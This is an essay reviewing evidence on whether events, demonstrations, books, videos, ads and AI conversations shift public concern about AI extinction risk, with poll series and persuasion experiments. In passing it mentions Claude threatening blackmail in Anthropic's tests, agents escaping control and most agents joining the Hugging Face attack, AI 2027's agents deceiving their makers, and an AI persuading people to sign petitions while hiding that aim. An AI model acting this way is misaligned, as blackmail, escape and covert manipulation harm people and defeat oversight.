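The experiment involved one short conversation with an AI about economics, so it is only a rough guide to how people would treat a human scientist warning about extinction. Its results apply most directly to chatbots such as whycare, which use a product of the AI industry to argue that the industry is dangerous. But the details about Altman show how easily an opponent could attack a human messenger too. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements and real photographs, and they found enough about Altman for both versions. Republicans read that he had given $200,000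 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

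## Do events and demonstrations change more minds than arguments?

Many people who worry about AI expect events to persuade sceptics whom no messenger could persuade. In a discussion held by The Argument, the magazine that published Jain's poll of voters, one speaker compared AI with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Another speaker, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that voters might not make AI a higher priority without a crisis.

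There has been no AI catastrophe to test this on, but there have been many smaller events, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026. Polls that repeat a question can show whether opinion moved at about the same time, but they are scarce because, as Our World in Data points out, most surveys on AI capture only a single moment.

### Six readings of one question

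The most useful series of polls on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Some events since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | (First reading, soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4) |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Statement on extinction risk, Bletchley Park summit |
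| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | Hinton's Nobel Prize |
| March 2025 | 37% | Release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 |
| June 2025 | 43% | Anthropic's blackmail tests |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | Reports of Adam Raine's suicide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults the question, and YouGov asked another 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs reports the low point at the end of 2024, and YouGov reports both 2025 results. For the last result, YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens.

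Americans were roughly as concerned about AI in spring 2026 as they had been three years earlier, after concern fell by ten points and then recovered. The first two readings after the extinction statement in May 2023 were both lower, though concern should have risen if each warning added to the effect of earlier ones.

The rise in spring 2025 could be a response to the news about Claude threatening to blackmail an executive, or to a warning that May from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. But people were already turning against AI more generally. YouGov found that the share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, before either piece of news, and to 47% in June. In April 2026 it was 46%.

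Some of the movement may be noise. The April 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points, and the margin for a difference between two such polls is about 5.4, so the six-point rise in spring 2025 barely exceeds it. The question's place in the survey also changed. YouGov explains that it was the last of three questions in April 2023. In 2026 it came near the end of a long survey, after people had rated their concern about dangers such as deepfakes and harmful weapons. A commenter under *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* says the wording is ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might still answer "very concerned" because it would be terrible.

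### The jump in 2023

The Pew Research Center asks more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, reports that the "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, and concludes that people trust AI less the more they see of it.

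Pew's surveys in between don't support that conclusion. The share was 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, rose to 52% by August 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since. Nearly all of the rise therefore happened in about eight months, and people have seen much more of AI since then without becoming more concerned on this measure.

This is the clearest case of American opinion moving with events. British opinion seems to have moved as well. YouGov (2023) found a ten-point increase in the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival, a sudden change after six years of tracking. YouGov's American series on extinction began in April 2023, so it may have missed most of a similar jump.

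The polls can't show which event was responsible for the change in opinion. Between December 2022 and August 2023, millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, Hinton left Google, and the extinction statement made headlines. The change could therefore be attributed to a demonstration, such as ChatGPT, or to experts, through the statement.

Opinion about jobs moved later. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. This rise came well before the wave of warnings in September 2026, so a pollster who first asked about jobs that month could easily have mistaken it for an effect of the warnings.

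### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The National's *AI could kill us all* (2026) calls his post the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, lists nine other researchers who had resigned and given warnings.

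SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that on 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Three days later Amodei published an essay in favour of deliberately pacing AI progress. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Donald Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and was soon calling such fears a hoax.

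In a Public First poll of 2,064 American adults for Politico, conducted from 13 to 15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. This includes 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents this perception of risk as fear in its headline. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says the result came "in the wake of" the industry's warnings, and SmarterArticles states outright that the week's events changed the numbers.

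A single poll can't show whether opinion has changed. The nearest earlier figure that SmarterArticles gives is from October 2025, when 53% of the people YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between 53% and 63% may not reflect a ten-point rise in a year. Someone who puts the chance of destruction at 15% might well call that a moderate risk without calling it likely.

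Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but it too gives no earlier figure for comparison. On a question it did repeat, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The warnings may have affected fears of extinction, but they don't seem to have turned many more people against AI in daily life.

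YouGov repeated its extinction question that September. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Because the earlier figures are from 2023, the poll can't show whether liberals' concern rose that September or before then.

The last full reading before the warnings, 45%, was taken about five months before Coxon resigned, and the Hugging Face hack happened in between. Concern was also already rising, by nine points in the 16 months to April, or a little over half a point a month. At that rate it would have reached about 48% by mid-September without the warnings. This forecast is crude, since most of the rise came in a single spring, but a reading of 48% would have been weak evidence that Coxon had persuaded anyone.

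### Why did only one side move?

Conservatives did not become more worried after the alarming news, although others did. This may be because they also heard the president dismiss the danger, while two left-wing members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, were proposing to ban superintelligence. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

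In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By April 2026, however, YouGov found that 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI to affect society negatively. Pew and YouGov asked different questions, so the comparison is loose, but some division probably came before Trump's remarks. The pattern resembles Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, in which the same information moved people with different values in different directions.

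The dates also make it hard to tell whether the warnings raised concern in Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings, but Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* had already reported in July that British adults increasingly thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

Surveys that were already under way on 8 September could give a better answer. Researchers could compare people who responded in the two days before Coxon's post with people who responded in the two days after Hubinger's, when little else had changed. They would have to check that the early and late respondents were similar, because people who answer a survey right away may follow the news more closely. They could question both groups again a month later to see whether any difference had lasted.

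### What people say changed their minds

Hinton is the best-known convert. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer thought so. In interviews that spring, he said he was impressed that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny, and that GPT-4 knew far more than any person despite having far fewer connections than a human brain. He also argued that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it at once, which brains can't do.

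Bengio has described changing his mind more slowly. He had known the arguments for years and had read a book on the subject by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but he didn't take the danger seriously enough to change his own work until ChatGPT came out. He has also said that he thought about his young grandson's future. The arguments hadn't changed, but a machine that had mastered language made it harder for him to treat the danger as a problem for later generations.

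Both men were surprised by what AI could do, which relates to the first claim in the usual case for AI risk. Neither had seen a system escape or resist shutdown. When Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research group, in 2025, he cited signs of deception and self-preservation in AI models, but he had already been worried for two years.

Williams and Newport, both writing in 2026, partly changed their minds, each only on the point his new evidence addressed. AI's results persuaded Williams about the direction of progress but not its speed or scale. Conversations with people connected to AI companies persuaded Newport that the warnings are sincere, but not that they are right.

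Such accounts leave out everyone who saw the same thing and didn't change their mind. LeCun knows the technology as well as Hinton and Bengio do and has watched the same models appear, but he remains unworried. So ChatGPT can't have been enough by itself to change Hinton's and Bengio's minds, and the difference must lie partly in what each man already believed about AI's goals and control.

People also tend to remember respectable reasons for changing their minds. A scientist who says that GPT-4 changed his mind sounds open to evidence, while one who says that his friends had all become worried sounds easily led. These stories therefore probably understate social influence. Events can also reassure people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, three worried participants, none of whom was profiled in a newspaper, lowered their estimates of the risk because governments had begun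 to pay attention to it.

### Does seeing it work better than reading about it?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people either to watch an AI system do something alarming or to read an accurate account of it. The closest evidence comes from studies with other purposes. Engagious's script did better with conservatives once it included the Hugging Face hack, but that wasn't the only change, and people heard about the hack rather than seeing it. The sceptics in the 2023 project predicted that even the events chosen as cruxes would change their views only slightly.

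Demonstrations probably help with sceptics who distrust the source of a report. The estimate of Owen, the lift engineer in the earlier examples, barely moved from 5% after he read an AI company's report of an escaped agent, because he distrusted the company. Suppose an investigator he trusts runs the test again in front of him and the agent escapes. If he now gives the escape as much weight as Mina did, who trusted the company, his estimate rises to 13.6%, as hers did. The demonstration would not change Mina's estimate, because she already believed the report.

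That benefit disappears if the company stages the demonstration itself. Owen may wonder how many attempts it took and what instructions the agent had. A film of an agent escaping looks the same whether the agent escaped in one run out of ten or one out of ten thousand, and the difference matters a great deal to how worried he should be. He would learn more from a sentence giving the number of runs. Because demonstrations are vivid, an experiment comparing them with written descriptions should also ask people how common they think the behaviour is. If the film raised p(doom) more than the text but left viewers greatly overestimating the failure rate, it would have persuaded them by misinforming them.

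A demonstration's effect also depends on which claim it supports. Watching an AI system write a working program in a minute may convince someone that AI is very capable, but it is little evidence about whether AI will pursue goals that people don't want. A sceptic like LeCun, who sees escapes as the result of bad engineering, would take even a real escape as evidence of a faulty sandbox.

### Useful AI changes minds too

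Experience can make people warmer towards AI as easily as it makes them more afraid. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) uses "skeptics" to mean people who distrust AI. It reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,522 American adults on 15 and 16 September 2026, a week after Coxon's resignation. After respondents reviewed 65 real examples of AI doing something useful, the share who trusted it rose from 41% to 55%.

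| Example | Said it made them trust AI more |
|---|---|
| Identifying military veterans at risk and connecting them to care | 56% |
| Stopping fraud before money left an account | 56% |
| Spotting pancreatic cancer up to three years before diagnosis | 55% |
| Early warnings of hurricanes, floods and extreme heat | 55% |
| Cutting deaths from sepsis by about 20% | 54% |

A rise of 14 points is large compared with the effects of most messages about AI risk, but the method exaggerates it. Every example was positive, Scribner mentions no comparison group, and after dozens of success stories, respondents seem likely to have given the answers they thought were wanted. The five best examples also scored almost the same, so people may have been responding to good news in general rather than to anything about cancer or fraud. Respondents also saw only descriptions, so the poll doesn't show whether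 people change their minds when an AI system finds their own tumour.

People can also trust current AI and still fear future systems. A patient whose cancer an AI system caught early can reasonably trust it with scans and still think that superintelligence could kill everyone. But the affect heuristic suggests that many people won't separate these judgements. Morning Consult could have tested this by asking about extinction before and after the examples, but Scribner reports no such question.

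The limited evidence on personal use of AI doesn't show that it reassures people about extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent AI users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. Using AI may have alarmed people, or people who followed the subject closely may have been more likely both to try it and to hear the warnings. Most of the frequent users in early 2023 were early adopters, so the same comparison could give a different result now.

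Experience with AI puts some people off for reasons unrelated to extinction. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because of worries about privacy and security. Even so, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use it every week.

Even proof that AI works doesn't always lead people to rely on it. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans who should read their medical scans if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both the AI and a human. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found similarly mixed views in September. Americans were hopeful about AI's scientific uses but wanted its development slowed, though not stopped.

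## Whom do books, videos and courses reach, and do people act?

Books, videos and courses mostly reach people who choose them, so their audiences are fairly easy to count, but it is hard to tell how they affect sceptics. By contrast, someone who has never wondered whether AI could kill everyone may still hear on the news that AI agents have hacked a company.

### A bestseller and its readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They make the usual case for AI risk, but with more certainty than most. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would take the resources people need and everyone would die, and they write that they "do not mean that as hyperbole."

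The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcovers. In the LessWrong discussion *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, one reader wondered what this meant, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. The list shows how a book's sales compared with others' that week but doesn't give the number of copies sold. An earlier forum discussion put pre-orders at about 5,000. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) gave no sales total but said the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

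Even a very successful book reaches a small part of the public. If 100,000 American adults read it and a tenth of them changed their minds, national opinion would move by about 0.004 percentage points. The authors' interviews probably mattered more, since MIRI counts millions of views for those on programmes such as *The Ezra Klein Show*.

Reviewers are a useful group because many of them read a book as part of their job. In *The Times*, Tom Whipple found this one compelling and could see no way to avoid the outcome it predicts. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called it extremely readable but fatally flawed, and in the *New York Times* Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Steven Levy of *Wired* thought its scenarios too bizarre to be true, but said he couldn't be sure they were wrong. Reading the whole argument evidently doesn't convert every doubtful reader, though nobody recorded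 what these reviewers believed beforehand.

The book's title may put some people off. In *Book review*, the environmental writer Jeremy Williams (2026) calls it hyperbolic, and the book wasn't on his list even though he had spent the year reading both positive and negative views of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that MIRI and its more moderate critics each think their sincere opinion also happens to be the better publicity. They can't both be right about every audience, and the publisher could have tested this cheaply by showing online shoppers the book under either a blunt or a mild title, chosen at random.

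MIRI's own evidence of the book's impact is mostly what people told it. Several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, and staff found strangers more aware of the issue. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) adds that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress. But MIRI also said in 2025 that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments work. In YouGov's polls, Americans' concern about extinction was about the same six months after publication as three months before.

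To mark the anniversary, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave away 1,000 electronic copies and encouraged people to send them to friends. A gift can reach someone who would never have bought the book, so the people who read these copies may have been more sceptical than those who bought one.

### A scenario with dates

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a free online scenario, in April 2025. It describes, partly month by month, how an American company uses AI agents to speed up AI research until the agents far surpass people and begin to deceive them. Competition with China makes it hard for the company to stop. Readers can choose an ending in which humanity dies out or one in which the company slows down and keeps control. In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it. A video about the scenario from 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context drew millions of views.

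A story can answer a sceptic who asks how any of this would happen. But it can seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it easier to picture and less probable. Whether a reader rejects one step or finds the story gripping, their reaction doesn't show whether the general argument is right.

The date in the title also gives sceptics a prediction to check. Some of the writers already expected events to take longer when they published the scenario, but many people will remember only the year. If 2027 passes without a superintelligence, those people may trust the next warning less.

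### What does a dollar of video buy?

Channels such as Robert Miles's, Rational Animations and AI in Context explain the same arguments in videos lasting from a few minutes to most of an hour. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared AI safety channels by the viewing minutes they produced per dollar. They weighted the minutes by the quality of the audience, how faithfully the message comes across, and how well it matches what they thought people most need to hear.

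adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × average minutes watched × *a* × *f* × *m*) / cost

Suppose a video costs $50,000 and gets 400,000 views of five minutes each. That is two million minutes, or 40 per dollar. Multiplying by an audience weight of 1 and the other two weights of 0.8 and 0.5 gives 16 adjusted minutes per dollar. If the person doing the calculation considers the audience unusually influential and gives it a weight of 3, the result is 48. Anyone with the channel's records can check the figure of 40, but the choice between 16 and 48 depends on that person's opinion of the audience.

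Viewing time also can't show how many sceptics changed their minds. Suppose a tenth of the 400,000 viewers are sceptics. For the same viewing minutes per dollar, the video could persuade one in 50 of them (800 people, at $62.50 each) or one in 500 (80 people, at $625 each).

A video can reach more sceptics than a book because video sites recommend videos to people who weren't looking for them. But the sites tend to pick people whose viewing habits suggest they will watch, and a sceptic can still scroll past. For people with less time, MIRI's *Take Action* recommends an 11-minute talk and a two-page summary, to start many conversations at every level of technical understanding.

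### Sites and courses

AISafety.info, which Miles founded, offers hundreds of short written answers to common questions, as well as a chatbot. A visitor can ask why people can't just unplug a dangerous AI and get a reply. This format is promising because, in the experiments on conspiracy theories, a single message that answered a person's own reasons had most of the effect of a full conversation. But a sceptic who considers the whole subject science fiction has little reason to visit, and visitor numbers don't show whether anyone found the answers convincing.

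Courses demand much more effort than books or videos. The charity BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which small groups discuss set readings with a facilitator. People have to apply, so most students already think the subject could matter. A course may teach them the argument very well, but their reaction is weak evidence of how people who would never apply would respond.

Surveys before and after a course can also show a change when nobody has changed their mind, because the more sceptical students may drop out. Imagine that 100 students begin with an average p(doom) of 15%. The average is 6% among the 40 who later drop out and 21% among the 60 who finish. If nobody changes their mind, the average in the final survey will be 21%, six points higher than in the first. Comparing each finisher's two answers would avoid this mistake, although it wouldn't show how the course would affect a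 sceptic who had to take it.

For a project, Wilson, a student who thanks BlueDot for its course, had 100 Americans each spend about three minutes reading one of four short texts. One reported experts' worries, another explained instrumental convergence and how AI could take goals literally, a third used an analogy for superintelligence, and the last told a story about people gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% of the readers said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

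Those figures are much stronger than AI Impacts' result, in which only 20% of people raised their p(doom) after reading an argument. Much of the gap probably comes from how people were asked. AI Impacts asked for their p(doom) before and after the reading, while Wilson asked only afterwards how the reading had affected them, which makes it easy to report an effect. He also had no control group that read something irrelevant, and twenty of the participants were his friends and family.

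He concludes that short explainers have a moderate effect on concern, but the statistic he cites, Cohen's *f*, measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how reading a text compares with reading nothing. The differences between the texts weren't statistically significant, so chance could explain why the story ranked first and the text on instrumental convergence ranked last.

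### "Do not accept"

Advertising can reach people who haven't sought out the subject. In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign built around a short film and the website *Do not accept*. The plans included showing the film in cinemas and putting up advertisements in New York (rcc, 2026, *rcc's Shortform*). A cinema audience should include many more sceptics than a reading group would.

The website imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. It lists five things that AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for:

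1. Their AIs are already escaping control.
2. Nobody understands how the systems work.
3. The companies keep breaking their safety commitments.
4. "This will very likely kill everyone."
5. They can't stop, because someone else might build it first.

Visitors can reply by adding their name, email address and town to a list of people who do not accept.

rcc, a LessWrong user, welcomed the campaign but doubted that it would convince anyone new to the subject. Neither the film nor the site defined superintelligence, which viewers might confuse with Donald Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI. The film said that superintelligence threatens everything people love, without saying why. It appealed to viewers' horror at extinction, but nearly everyone already agrees that extinction would be bad. What viewers lacked, in rcc's opinion, was a reason to connect extinction with AI,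 and they had to visit a website to look for one.

Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know about murderous machines from films such as *The Terminator*. He thinks there are plenty of introductions for people who enjoy arguments but too few for people who respond to emotion first. rcc agreed about emotion but said that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots, not *The Terminator*. Another user, Seth Herd, argued that any advertising is better than none, because a cause that doesn't advertise looks like one that few people care about.

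The website has more evidence than the film, but the evidence is uneven in quality. For the first claim, it cites the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. For the second, it quotes a 2020 paper by Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models. The paper credits the success of some network designs to "divine benevolence", but this was a joke about a narrow engineering choice, and a sceptical machine-learning researcher would recognise it as one.

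The fourth claim matters most, and it has the weakest support. The site's sources for it are the 2023 extinction statement, a later statement on superintelligence, the September Politico poll and a United Nations report on the decline of other species. People can sign the 2023 statement without thinking extinction is likely. The poll measures only what the public fears, and the fate of other species is at best an analogy. rcc's complaint about the missing link therefore applies to the website too.

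MIRI could test whether the advertising works by running the film in a random half of a group of similar cities and comparing sign-ups between the two halves, since people enter their town on the form. That would measure action, though many of the people who signed up might already have been worried.

### Half the public, and three hundred marchers

MIRI argued in 2024 that regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it, because elected politicians want to please voters. This depends on people acting on their beliefs, and so far few have.

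In YouGov's October 2025 poll for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 American adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles also reports that 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But only 6% of voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues.

SmarterArticles offers two more signs of inaction, both weaker than they look. Healthcare topped Gallup's March 2026 list of national worries, with 61% worried a great deal, and AI wasn't among the 16 subjects. But Gallup chose the subjects, so AI's absence doesn't show how much people worried about it. The article also says that behaviour didn't change after the warnings of September 2026. Its most exact measure of the gap is the turnout of about 300 at a London march, but that march took place in February, more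 than six months before those warnings, and in a different country from the polls.

The gap is still real, and there are several possible reasons for it. Some people who answer "somewhat likely" may never have thought about the question before, and the answer commits them to nothing. Others may firmly believe it but see nothing useful they can do. MIRI tries to address this by asking people to contact their representatives and pledge to march in Washington. The march will go ahead only if 100,000 others pledge, so that nobody risks joining a tiny crowd. Those 100,000 would be about one in 1,400 of the Americans who apparently expect AI to destroy humanity.

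### Getting people to sign

The best evidence on moving people from opinion to action comes from the UK AI Security Institute's experiments on petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the first with 8,000 British adults in September 2025 and the second with 9,950 in March 2026. The procedure was much the same each time:

1. Participants said how much they supported a real petition and the organisation behind it.
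2. Most then had a text conversation with an AI that tried to get them to sign, without revealing that this was its aim. About a fifth discussed a neutral subject instead.
3. Participants rated their support again and had the chance to sign.

To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. The researchers counted only those who finished. Conversations of about seven minutes still raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

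In the first experiment, the AI also led people to give the organisation an average of £0.08 more of their study bonus, which ranged from £0.50 to £4. People could also raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked about the petition made 2.3 more clicks. The increase in clicks came partly from a petition on child poverty and was not significant when that petition was excluded.

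For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of persuading people to sign. The table gives four of them.

| What the AI concentrated on | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| Any mixture of the other seven methods | 23.7 |
| A concrete plan for when and how to act | 21.2 |
| A series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

In the first experiment, support for the petition tended to rise more in conditions where people said they had learned more, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 15 conditions. Learning was only weakly correlated with signing (−0.15), but a conversation full of facts still got far more signatures than a neutral chat, so facts didn't discourage people from signing.

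Attitude change didn't predict signing in the second experiment either. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.18, compared with 0.05 in the first experiment. Both experiments had few conditions, so by a rough calculation the true correlation could be as high as 0.5 in the first and even higher in the second. The correlations also compare conditions rather than individuals, so people whose minds changed may still have been more likely to sign. Even so, someone choosing between two scripts can't assume that the one that changes more minds will also get more signatures.

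The rise in signing came mainly from existing supporters, so self-selection isn't always a drawback. Studying people who are already worried teaches us little about how to persuade sceptics, but many of them may act if someone asks them to. Books and videos that only confirm their audience's fears could still help a campaign if they also tell people what to do next.

None of the ten petitions concerned extinction from AI. The closest opposed facial recognition, and others covered subjects such as trees, pigs and nuclear war. Participants were paid to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right technique, and the same is probably true of AI risk.

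### Getting people to give

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a later experiment that compared an AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each of 2,888 people had a typed conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

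The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. That is easier for a children's charity than for a campaign against superintelligence, because campaigners can't say how much a pound or a signature reduces the risk. But they can say how many lawmakers have signed a statement and which lawmaker the listener should write to.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another chance to donate. Neither the AI's conversation nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on how much they gave this time. Save the Children keeps the first gift whether or not the effect lasts, but MIRI will need its supporters to travel to Washington, perhaps long after they pledged.
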